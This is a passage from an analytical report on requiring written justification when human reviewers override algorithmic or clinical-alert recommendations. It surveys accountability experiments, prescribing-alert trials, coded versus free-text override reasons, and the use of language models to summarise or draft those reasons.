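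Showing participants the adviser's accuracy rate increased their reliance on both the human and the algorithm for the operating decision. For the reporting decision, it still increased reliance on the human but had much less effect on reliance on the algorithm. The researchers' explanation is that people under pressure examine advice more critically, notice that a rate below 100% implies mistakes, and forgive an algorithm less readily than a person.

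In this experiment, everyone who made a reporting decision faced the same pressure, whether or not they followed the advice. The pressure still favoured the algorithm when participants knew nothing about its track record. This is a problem for two-sided requirements, which ask for reasons whether reviewers follow or override the system. If "the system recommended it" is accepted as a good reason, following is easier to defend than overriding. Telling reviewers how often the system is wrong might correct some of the imbalance.

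The experiment provides only limited evidence, for two reasons. A loan applicant might want a high valuation for reasons unrelated to scrutiny, so the two contexts differ in more than the need to justify. The weight of advice also measures how much people rely on advice, and that reliance is good only when the advice is good.

### When the system supplies the reasons

A reviewer who must explain her decision could also borrow an explanation from the software. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such ready-made reasons in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs contests for ventures with a social purpose. There, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a global health challenge should advance to the next round.

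The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with a written rationale. They tested the effect of the AI's rationales, which a reviewer might paste into a required justification, but they didn't test the effect of requiring screeners to justify their decisions.

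Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry with either form of AI assistance than without it. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, adding a rationale made no significant difference. When the grounds were subjective, screeners given a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often. This held for both experts and non-experts. Yet screeners could learn little from the rationale about how the model had arrived at its recommendation. As Lane and colleagues point out, GPT-4 produces the recommendation and the rationale from the same statistical patterns, and the rationale is a plausible story that fits the recommendation.

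Records of mouse movements and clicks showed that screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended failure on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they had a rationale to examine. Lane and colleagues interpret this as early evidence of scrutiny, but acknowledge that screeners who already wanted to disagree may have been looking for grounds to do so. Such a search would be the self-justification that accountability researchers warn about.

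A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, raises the concern that written rationales lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. In the working-paper version, Lane and Boussioux report a dataset of 3,002 screening decisions.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's blog post from August 2026, reports second-hand on a comparison of screeners' decisions with the verdicts of four human experts. Seeing the AI's recommendation without a rationale brought screeners closer to those verdicts. Adding a rationale cancelled the gain, mainly because screeners rejected more entries that the experts would have advanced. According to the post, screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, against 54% when they worked alone. The post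 also says that rationales led to fewer "productive overrides", in which somebody checks a persuasive recommendation independently and rightly rejects it.

When an office requires written reasons, a system that generates explanations for its recommendations creates a new inequality. Caseworkers who agree with the system can copy its explanation, while those who disagree have to write their own and argue against a fluent text. If the office requires reasons for accepting recommendations as well as for overriding them, it might then collect many well-written reasons for acceptance that no person thought of.

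### Responsibility and blame

Explanation rules are supposed to keep a person responsible for the decision. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how restricting people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. In the experiment, 274 online participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each situation had six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before rating their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

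Participants with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six options, and there was no significant difference among the latter three groups. The test statistic (*H* = 98.87) gives an epsilon-squared of about 0.36, a large effect, which means that group membership accounts for roughly 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings. Participants did not clearly assign the responsibility elsewhere. Their ratings of the AI's developer did not differ significantly between groups, and epsilon-squared for their ratings of the AI itself was only 0.04.

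A one-sided form leaves the caseworker with two options, so on this evidence she should still feel responsible for what she accepts. But participants in the drone experiment could also reject every action on offer, and did so in only about 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call that option a pseudo-choice, because rejecting everything couldn't save the drone. An override that takes an hour of paperwork and a meeting with the team leader might also come to feel like a pseudo-choice, and the reviewer could then stop feeling responsible for errors she misses.

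The experiment didn't test the effect of explaining by itself, because participants in every group answered three open questions about their reasoning after each decision. Choosing from fewer options didn't improve their accuracy until only one was left, when the AI was in effect making the decision.

How responsible a reviewer feels is separate from how much others will blame her. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer studied blame of clinicians in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They asked 2,000 US adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended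 nonstandard care, the doctor gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to consider a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if it had missed it too.

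These results support McLaughlin and Spiess's modeling assumption that a failed override is worse for the reviewer than other mistakes. A reviewer's fear of being blamed for contradicting a system isn't necessarily irrational. A deviation record may add to that fear, because it keeps the system's recommendation next to her decision, where anyone looking for someone to blame can later compare the two. It could also protect her if she recorded a good reason. The mock-jury experiments compare agreement with disagreement, and don't show how much a written reason would help.

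### How far students and online workers stand in for officials

Experiments with students and online workers are good evidence that an effect can occur, but they don't reliably show how large it would be in a public office. The clearest reason for caution comes from the cockpit research, where imposed accountability reduced errors in a laboratory task but made no significant difference among professional pilots.

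In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found that the effects of accountability differed considerably from those in earlier laboratory studies. Accountability could lead staff to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Pressure to conform is likely to be stronger in a caseworker's office than in the laboratory, because a caseworker deals with her team leader every day, while a student who justifies an answer to an experimenter will probably never see him again.

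Expertise doesn't always change the result. Lane and colleagues found that experts judging real contest entries were as susceptible to written rationales as non-experts. The persuasive effect of fluent explanations may carry over to officials better than the benefits of accountability do.

The effects of doing the task for months or years are harder to reproduce in a laboratory. A participant who writes reasons for an hour may take the task more seriously than a caseworker filling in her four-hundredth form. As the caseworker learns which sentences nobody questions, any improvement in her thinking could fade, while filling in the form would still irritate her. None of these experiments follows reviewers for long enough to test this.

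Even officials doing their own jobs might behave differently in an experiment. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) use a mathematical model and a simulation based on data from a court experiment to show how a study's design can affect how much people follow recommendations. In their model, judges might follow a system more as they see its recommendations in a larger share of cases, and less as they see it make more mistakes or issue more high-risk warnings. An experimenter who plants errors in 40% of cases, to have enough of them to analyse, may therefore make participants trust the system less than they would trust one that is wrong in 1% of cases.

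## Clinical trials of written justification

Medical researchers have run trials lasting a year or more in which clinicians had to explain overrides in their normal work, while colleagues in other practices did not have to. The overrides were orders for drugs and tests.

### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor enters an order in a patient's electronic health record, the software checks it against the patient's age, diagnoses and other drugs, and shows a warning if the combination matches a rule. Here, the warning is the recommendation, the doctor is the reviewer, and going ahead with the order is the override.

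Some alerts take more effort to override than others. A doctor can ignore a notice at the edge of the screen. A soft alert interrupts her until she dismisses it with a click. A hard stop blocks the order, and she has to call someone, usually the pharmacy, to get it released. Clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those that seem clinically unimportant, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet.

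Making doctors respond to an alert may achieve little by itself. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied alerts about prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors dropped the order after 25% of alerts that required a response and 28% of ordinary alerts that didn't.

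Under accountable justification, other people can read the clinician's written reason. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes a small pilot trial in which a doctor who prescribed an antibiotic for a cold saw a short summary of the guideline and a box for a free-text reason. Other clinicians could read that reason in the patient's record. If the doctor left the box empty, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the order, she didn't need to give a reason and no note appeared.

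This requirement is one-sided but mild, since doctors can leave the box empty and still place the order. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for the larger trial that followed, explains that the prompt signals to doctors that prescribing is not recommended. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, add that the box slows doctors' thinking and that a poor reason could damage their reputation among peers.

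Most of these alerts apply fixed rules that people wrote, whereas many AI systems learn their recommendations from data. The reviewer's situation is much the same with both. To override a recommendation, she has to stop, type something and expect colleagues to read it, and she can avoid all this by accepting the recommendation.

Other features of the prescribing trials are less applicable to the benefits office. A doctor can know the rule behind an alert and when it doesn't apply, and programmers can build in the known exceptions. In the antibiotic pilot, they suppressed the alert for patients with conditions such as heart failure or chronic lung disease. Nobody can write a similar list for a learned model whose mistakes follow no stated rule. The doctor also chooses a treatment before the alert appears, while the caseworker in the benefits office sees the recommendation before she has formed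 a view. Automation bias can therefore affect her decision more, and trials of prescribing alerts provide little evidence about that effect.

### Antibiotics for colds

Meeker, Linder and colleagues ran the best-known trial of accountable justification, reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016). The 18-month trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers measured how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza, which antibiotics don't normally help.

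The researchers tested accountable justification alongside two other interventions. "Suggested alternatives" displayed other treatments when a clinician entered an antibiotic. "Peer comparison" was a monthly email that compared the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the "top performers", who had the lowest rates. They randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three interventions. All clinicians, including those in the control group, first received some education about the guidelines.

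| Intervention | Prescribing rate at start | Rate at month 18 | Change relative to control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |

The prescribing rate fell by 18 percentage points with the justification prompt. It also fell by 11 points in the control group, perhaps because clinicians there had also received the education and knew that researchers were watching. The prompt therefore accounts for only the remaining 7 points. That is still a large effect for a text box, since it removed about half of the prescribing that would otherwise have remained.

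Peer comparison also had a clear effect, while the result for suggested alternatives was compatible with no effect. The effects of the two successful interventions add up to about 12 points. This is consistent with Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), which reports that they prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients.

The confidence intervals overlap too much to show that the box worked better than the emails. This matters for rule design because the emails did not obstruct individual overrides. A doctor with a good reason to prescribe could do so without typing a justification, and one prescription would barely change her monthly rate. But ranking doctors this way makes sense only because a lower rate is nearly always better for these diagnoses. In an office where many overrides are correct, the same email would push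 reviewers towards missing errors in the recommendations.

The earlier pilot had found no significant effect. Wang and Groene (2020), in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, report an odds ratio of 0.98 for it, almost no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 2.29. That interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm, so the pilot doesn't contradict the bigger trial.

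### After the prompt is switched off

*Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed the practices for 12 months after the interventions ended. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had used the justification prompt. In the control practices it kept falling, from 14.2% to 11.8%, so most of the prompt's advantage disappeared within a year.

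In the peer-comparison practices, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers suggested that the emails may have led clinicians to see careful prescribing as part of their professional identity. An earlier conference report in The Hospitalist, based on 3,192 visits after the interventions ended, had called their effects durable, but the full year of follow-up doesn't support that description for the prompt.

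The relapse after the prompt was removed suggests that it had worked more as a burden or a reminder than by teaching doctors when antibiotics are useless, since they should have remembered what they had learned. In terms of the model, the prompt mainly raised *c*, the burden of explaining an override, and did less to improve *p*, the doctor's estimate that the recommendation was wrong. If so, an organisation that wants the benefit would have to keep the prompt running, and doctors would have to keep spending time on it.

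### Tests and treatment in older patients

Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, tested the method in 60 practices with 371 clinicians in the Chicago area. Their trial, BEAGLE, also ran for 18 months. The researchers offered all clinicians a short online course, and half of the practices also got alerts that described possible harms and appealed to social norms. For example, an alert might note that most colleagues rarely or never order a PSA test (a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer) for men over 75 without a diagnosis of the disease.

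Two of the three alerts asked for a written reason, with a default note if the doctor gave none. One covered PSA tests in men aged 76 and over. Testing fell from 32.0 to 28.5 per 100 patients in the practices with alerts and rose from 28.2 to 32.4 in the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the two changes was 8.7 per 100. The other alert covered urine tests in women aged 65 and over with no specific symptoms, and the adjusted difference was 5.5 per 100.

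The third alert warned against lowering blood sugar too far in diabetes patients aged 75 and over, and had no justification box. Its effect was much smaller, 1.4 per 100. The missing box may not explain the difference, because stopping a long-standing treatment is a different decision from skipping a test. Persell and colleagues did not compare alerts with and without these behavioural features, so they cannot say which feature produced the effects.

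Another weakness of the urine result is that the researchers counted a test as unjustified if the record held no diagnostic code for a relevant symptom, so a doctor could improve her figures by recording a symptom and ordering the test anyway. However, total urinalyses among older women fell slightly, by 1.0 per 100 relative to control, which suggests that at least part of the change was real.

In the year after the alerts ended, PSA testing rose again in the practices that had used them, but the reduction in urine testing lasted, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). The reduction in urine testing may have lasted because doctors had partly learned to document symptoms better, a habit that might have been easier to keep than not testing.

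### Opioids for acute pain

The clearest null result comes from *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022). The trial covered 48 practices in three US health systems and 22,616 patients with new pain, such as back pain or headache, who had received no opioids in the past year. Every doctor who ordered an opioid for such a patient, including those in the control group, saw an alert with a guideline. Some practices added a request for a written reason, some added monthly comparison emails, and some added both.

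Doctors prescribed opioids to 4.2% of patients in the control group, 3.6% with the justification request, 2.6% with the emails and 1.9% with both. After adjustment for differences between practices and health systems, the odds ratio for justification was 0.74 (confidence interval 0.46 to 1.18), so the trial does not show whether the request cut prescribing substantially or had no effect. The emails had a significant effect, but the practices that received them were already prescribing less before the first email went out, perhaps because doctors knew the emails were coming.

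Several things could explain the weaker result for justification. The health systems' software committees had asked the researchers to leave out the default note, so an empty box left no visible trace. The control group's alert may already have reduced prescribing. The researchers had planned for a prescribing rate of about 20%, but after years of campaigns against opioid overuse, the overall rate was 3.1%. Habitual prescriptions may have largely disappeared, leaving those for which doctors had stronger reasons.

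Across all four groups, doctors went ahead with their orders after 88% of alerts. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the doctors had made up their minds before entering the orders. This fits the laboratory finding that people who have to justify a decision after committing to it tend to defend it.

### A block on a dangerous drug pair

Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger measure than a justification box: a nearly hard stop on orders combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both drugs can cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either the stop or usual practice. A doctor who met the stop had to call the pharmacy to continue with the order, as International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* explains.

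The researchers counted an alert as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had received treatment late, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". He may have regarded the delay itself as a harm.

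A doctor who is sure of her decision loses a minute to a text box, but a block may make her patient wait until the pharmacy releases the drug. Weighing the four delays properly also requires knowing how many bleeds the block prevented, which the ten-minute measure can't show.

### Where a prompt is likely to help

Conditions in the antibiotic trial were almost ideal for requiring written justification. The guideline was usually right, the programmers had excluded many of the known exceptions, and doctors who departed from it were often following a habit or giving in to a patient. These doctors resembled the overconfident reviewer in the model, whose decisions improved when the form deterred her from overriding recommendations.

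Whether the prompt does more good than harm depends on how often the guideline is right, as a hypothetical calculation shows. A reduction of 7 percentage points prevents 70 prescriptions in 1,000 visits. If 5% of those 70 patients needed the antibiotic, the prompt does more good than harm unless going without a needed antibiotic is more than 19 times as bad as taking an unnecessary one. If 40% needed it, that threshold falls to 1.5 times.

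The caseworker's situation is closer to the second case. She doubts the refusal because she knows something the tax data don't include, and the system's designers have not listed outdated data as an exception. The success of a prompt discouraging antibiotics for colds is no reason to expect a similar prompt to improve her decisions.

### Did the trials measure wrongly deterred overrides?

Meeker and colleagues chose diagnoses for which antibiotics are not normally appropriate, and their main outcome counted every avoided prescription as an improvement. If an unusual patient did need an antibiotic and the doctor withheld it because of the alert, that would also have counted as an improvement.

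The same problem affects PSA tests, because Persell and colleagues did not separate tests ordered because of symptoms from routine screening. Brown and colleagues report that in a pilot for the trial, physicians rated 9 of the 15 written reasons for PSA tests as clinically appropriate. Some tests that trigger the alert are therefore reasonable, but the trial would have counted deterring them as a success.

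BEAGLE also measured safety outcomes. Emergency visits and hospital stays for urinary infections or sepsis did not increase relative to control, which is reassuring about the urine tests. Very high blood sugar became slightly more common, by 0.47 per 100, among diabetes patients whose sugar had previously been tightly controlled, but the diabetes alert had no justification box. The follow-up was too short to show whether skipping PSA tests led to harm.

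In the opioid trial, doctors abandoned the order after 53 of 447 alerts. The published outcomes cover later opioid use but not pain relief, so they can't show whether any of those patients should have had the drug. Independent doctors could review these orders without knowing which trial group they came from, but the review would still miss orders that doctors never entered because they expected the alert.

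### A trial with a learned model

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, 2026) describes a trial of accountable justification in a setting closer to AI advice. A machine-learning model uses health records to estimate each patient's risk of an opioid overdose in the next three months. The researchers randomly assigned primary care practices in one US health system to usual care, a visible flag for high-risk patients, or the flag plus prompts.

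In the third group, a doctor sees a request for a written reason if she starts a high-risk patient on opioids, orders a high dose or combines opioids with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. She can dismiss or postpone the request. She can also open a document that explains the model's limitations and how often it misclassifies patients.

Comparing the second and third groups will help separate the effect of seeing a risk flag from the effect of the prompts. It won't fully isolate the effect of written justification, because the third group also gets a prompt to prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. Also, the model only selects which patients trigger the prompts, while fixed rules determine which prescriptions need a reason.

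The main outcome is a score for safer prescribing, with one point each for an active naloxone prescription, a low opioid dose or none, and no overlap with benzodiazepines. A doctor who lowers a dose that her patient needed would still raise the score. The researchers expect results by mid-2027.

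## Override reasons in tick boxes and in free text

The prescribing trials counted what doctors ordered after a prompt asked them for reasons. An engineer who wants to fix an alert also needs to know the reasons themselves. How much she can learn from the log depends on whether doctors pick a reason from a list or type their own.

### Two hospitals with the same alerts

Seidling, Paterno and colleagues (2010), in *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides*, compared two existing hospital prescribing systems that used the same database of drug interactions. One offered coded reasons for an override and the other a text box. The researchers kept only alerts that appeared in both systems and that doctors had to acknowledge, 15,636 of them in a year. The reasons in the coded system matched those in the free-text system only 46% of the time.

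Doctors with a text box gave many reasons that weren't on the coded system's list. They often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why, which an engineer would want to know. But their entries were full of typing errors, and they wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways. Anyone counting the reasons would have to group these together, whereas the coded system gives the total at once.

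The two systems were used by different doctors treating different patients, so part of the mismatch may reflect real differences in their reasons for overriding, and the 46% is not an error rate for either system. But those differences can't explain why a reason missing from the list never appears in the coded log.

### What the lists contain

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the lists of override reasons used at ten US healthcare organisations. They found 177 distinct reasons, with between 3 and 100 options at each site. Half of the reasons (89) had nothing to do with drug interactions. At some sites, a doctor could override a warning about two interacting drugs by giving the reason that the patient was not pregnant. Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, some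 because their software allowed nothing else.

Doctors chose one of these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times, in about 4% of the overrides with a reason. Wright and colleagues take this as proof that users don't always pick an accurate reason. The true share of careless answers is probably higher, because a doctor who clicks the first option without reading it can't be detected if that option happens to be plausible.

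Three groups of reasons made up 78% of the total: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. However, one site supplied two thirds of the recorded reasons, so this ranking largely reflects that site's list.

Two of the ten sites required doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert. Doctors overrode 93% of alerts at one and 90% at the other, compared with about 90% across the remaining eight. This is weak evidence because the sites differed in many other ways, but it gives no sign that a compulsory tick deterred anyone from overriding. In the model's terms, ticking a box may take so little effort that it hardly changes the threshold for overriding. If so, a coded list would do little to discourage overrides, good or bad.

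Some options record a planned action rather than a reason for the override. A doctor who ticked "will monitor" usually still had to order the blood test separately, and could forget. Ticking "defer to pharmacist" didn't necessarily send anything to the pharmacist.

A more recent example shows how a list of reasons can hide disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times, and 650 times they ticked that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The list had no option for disagreeing with the alert. The 98 free-text comments included disagreement, reports that patients couldn't tolerate the drug, and complaints about disrupted work. A manager who counted only the ticks might conclude that doctors accepted the advice but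 were postponing it.

### Whether a stated reason shows that the override was right

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. About 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but this share varied widely by type of alert.

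| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Substitution of a drug on the hospital's approved list | 82.5% |
| Substitution because of age | 26.4% |
| Substitution because of kidney function | 2.2% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the model implies that a demanding form might improve decisions about kidney function, where nearly all overrides were wrong, but would probably make decisions about duplicate drugs worse. The table covers all overrides, and those that doctors would drop if they had to explain them might be better or worse than average. But the share of wrong overrides differs so much between these alert types that a hospital has little reason to apply the same justification requirement to every alert.

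The reason a doctor selects may add little to what the type of alert already shows. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) looked at alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. In 180 of the overrides that the researchers checked, prescribers said that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and 32% of those overrides were appropriate. Of all the overrides they checked, 29% were appropriate, so the stated reason gave almost no indication of whether to trust the decision.

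A patient's past tolerance of a drug is a much stronger reason to override an allergy alert than a kidney alert. A patient who has taken the drug without a reaction is probably not allergic to it, but their kidneys may have got worse since the last prescription. Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, judged 40 of 48 allergy overrides appropriate, 30 of them because the patient had tolerated the drug.

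Rehr and colleagues wanted to know what doctors in intensive care meant when they overrode an alert and ticked "Inaccurate warning". It was one of six options, none of which let them add a comment. Doctors chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. The researchers checked 93 of the 268 against patients' records and judged 66% of them appropriate, but they judged none of the 15 overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate.

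In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) judged 68% of 496 interaction overrides in primary care appropriate. Part of the gap between this figure and that of Rehr and colleagues may come from the standard Rehr and colleagues used. They counted an interaction override as inappropriate if it exposed the patient to the harm the alert warned about, however rare that harm was. Rehr and colleagues suggest that intensive-care doctors may have called such alerts inaccurate because they were already watching the patient closely. Because the doctors had no room to comment, a reader of the log can't tell whether they called an alert inaccurate for that reason or by mistake.

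### What clinicians type

Brown and colleagues read all 560 free-text justifications from three pilot projects at clinics in Chicago in 2019. The alerts concerned opioids, drugs that are risky for older patients, and unnecessary tests. As in the antibiotic pilot, clinicians' colleagues could read the reasons, and if a clinician left the box empty, the system recorded a default note.

Clinicians left the free-text box empty in more than a third of cases. They gave a reason after 76% of opioid alerts but only 21% of alerts about tests. The average entry was 29 characters long, about the length of one clinician's "has tried 4 other therapies".

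The most informative entries contained facts about the patient that a list's designer would be unlikely to foresee, such as a gout attack in someone with a transplanted kidney. Other entries cited the patient's wishes. One read only "Pt insistence", and in another, the clinician wrote that a man wanted a prostate test because his father had died of prostate cancer. The physicians who reviewed the entries rated both as inappropriate. Some clinicians wrote that they were "covering for Dr. X" or that a surgeon had requested the test. Many wrote some version of "benefits outweigh risk", which is a standard option on the coded lists, so their entries gave little more information than a tick would have.

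The three reviewing physicians rated the appropriateness of 65% of the entries as uncertain. They saw only the text, not the rest of the patient's record, so this doesn't mean the decisions were doubtful. They reached a verdict on 36 of the 38 reasons for tests, but were uncertain about 78% of the reasons for starting an opioid. The alerts about tests depended on a fairly narrow question that a few words can answer, such as whether the patient had a relevant symptom, while it takes longer to explain why someone's pain justifies an opioid.

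The benefits caseworker's reason, "Employer closed in March", is narrow. It fits in 25 characters, and a reader can check it. A reason such as "Applicant's account was convincing" is only slightly longer but much harder to assess.

People seldom fill in an optional text box. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, report that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals entered text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of this text was meaningless characters. In the primary-care practices that Slight and colleagues studied, providers chose "other" for 19.7% of overrides but explained it in text for only 3.6%. Making the box compulsory doesn't solve the problem, because users often type a space or random characters to get past the screen, according to earlier research that Wright and colleagues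 cite. The default note in the Chicago pilots may be a reasonable compromise, because it let clinicians skip the box but showed their colleagues that they had skipped it.

### The costs of free text

Typing usually takes longer than ticking, but a long list can reverse that. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records* (2016), a review, notes that finding and entering a code may take a clinician longer than summarising the consultation in words. In the study by Wright and colleagues, doctors at the site with 100 options gave a reason for only 12% of overrides. The length of the list can't be the whole explanation, though, because at two sites with three options each, doctors gave reasons for 8% and 82% of overrides.

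Small details of screen layout affect how much people write. *How to Develop and Implement a Computerized Decision Support System* (2021) compares two Swiss hospital systems that asked doctors why they were prescribing an antibiotic. In one, the text box appeared only after the doctor typed "Other", and few doctors used it. In the other, the box was easy to find and doctors typed much more, but many of their entries repeated options already on the list. An organisation could therefore mistake a change in screen layout for a change in its reviewers' reasons.

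A reviewer can also invent a reason after deciding to override, whether she ticks a box or writes a sentence, but an invented sentence is likely to be more convincing. The best protection is a specific fact that someone can check against the file. The check can show that the decision had support, but the fact may not be what led her to override.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on what the organisation uses the log for. Engineers correcting a faulty system need enough informative comments about each kind of recommendation, and can ignore overrides left without a comment. Someone reviewing a caseworker's refusal of an application needs the reason for that particular decision, and comments on other files can't replace it.

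### Sorting the text with a language model

Language models make free text easier to analyse, which weakens one of the main arguments for tick boxes. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center typed 85,886 comments on alerts in one year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had both GPT-4 and two physicians summarise 3,919 of these comments, covering eight alerts. Five experts rated the summaries without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the physicians') and about as clear and accurate, and they found no invented content.

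The researchers had first removed blanks, single characters and entries such as "n/a" and "ok". This improves the summary but hides how often people avoided giving a reason. The summaries listed reasons with a few sample comments, which help an engineer look for a fault but don't show how common each reason is.

To count free-text reasons, the model has to assign each entry to a category. *Factors and determinants of primary care to tertiary care referrals in Singapore* (2026) did this for doctors' reasons for referring patients to specialists, using a tool based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers allowed one reason per referral and audited a sample of 100 notes. The same method would work for overrides, but if a caseworker wrote that the tax data are old and the applicant has a new baby, a single label would leave out one of those reasons. Anyone who keeps the original text can add a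 category later and sort every entry again, which isn't possible with tick boxes alone.

Other researchers are trying similar methods on related text. *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* (2025) applies ChatGPT to 778 comments that Stanford Hospital staff typed under "Other" when an AI system warned that a patient might be deteriorating. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on doctors' reasons for stopping a drug. In some new projects, people still sort the comments. For example, in the study described in *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025), human-factors experts will read the comments of doctors who override a machine-learning alert about opioid overdose.

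### Letting software draft the reason

A language model could also write the justification, which would save the reviewer time and might restore some of the overrides that a long form deters. But the text would then be weaker evidence of what the reviewer knew. When a caseworker types "employer closed in March", a reader learns that fact and that she knew it. If software drafts the sentence from the file and she clicks "confirm", the reader can't be sure that the fact is right or that she knew it.

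The draft may also be wrong. In *Validation of automated paper screening for esophagectomy systematic review* (2025), a GPT model decided which medical papers belonged in a review and justified each decision. Human screeners found the justifications generally thorough, but some cited criteria that didn't exist. The justifications averaged at least 1,400 characters, about fifty times as long as the clinicians' entries in Chicago. The model was explaining its own decisions rather than a person's, but a caseworker with thirty files waiting would be unlikely to check that much text for each override.

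If software drafts the reasons, their length and fluency would also stop being signs of the reviewer's effort. An office could test this by asking the software to justify both accepting and overriding the same recommendation. If both drafts read well, a well-written reason is not good evidence that the reviewer thought about the case.

Having software draft override reasons does less damage if the reviewer supplies the facts and the software only tidies the wording, provided that the office keeps both versions. SNOMED International, which maintains a widely used set of medical codes, gives similar advice in *free text with natural language processing* about software that turns a clinician's text into codes. It recommends storing the original text, the code and the wording the clinician saw when confirming the code, and adds that this is often necessary for legal reasons. The equivalent for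 a drafted override reason would be to store the reviewer's original text, the software's version and the reviewer's changes to it, so that an auditor could see which facts came from the reviewer.

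## Case reports from offices that log deviations

In the American hospitals that required a reason for overrides, doctors still overrode at least nine in ten drug alerts. Polish job counsellors, who also had to give reasons, changed fewer than six in every thousand of their software's results. A justification rule can't explain both figures by itself. Case reports can describe what else was going on in each workplace, though their sources range from researchers' interviews to campaigners' complaints and allegations in a lawsuit.

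### How Poland sorted the unemployed

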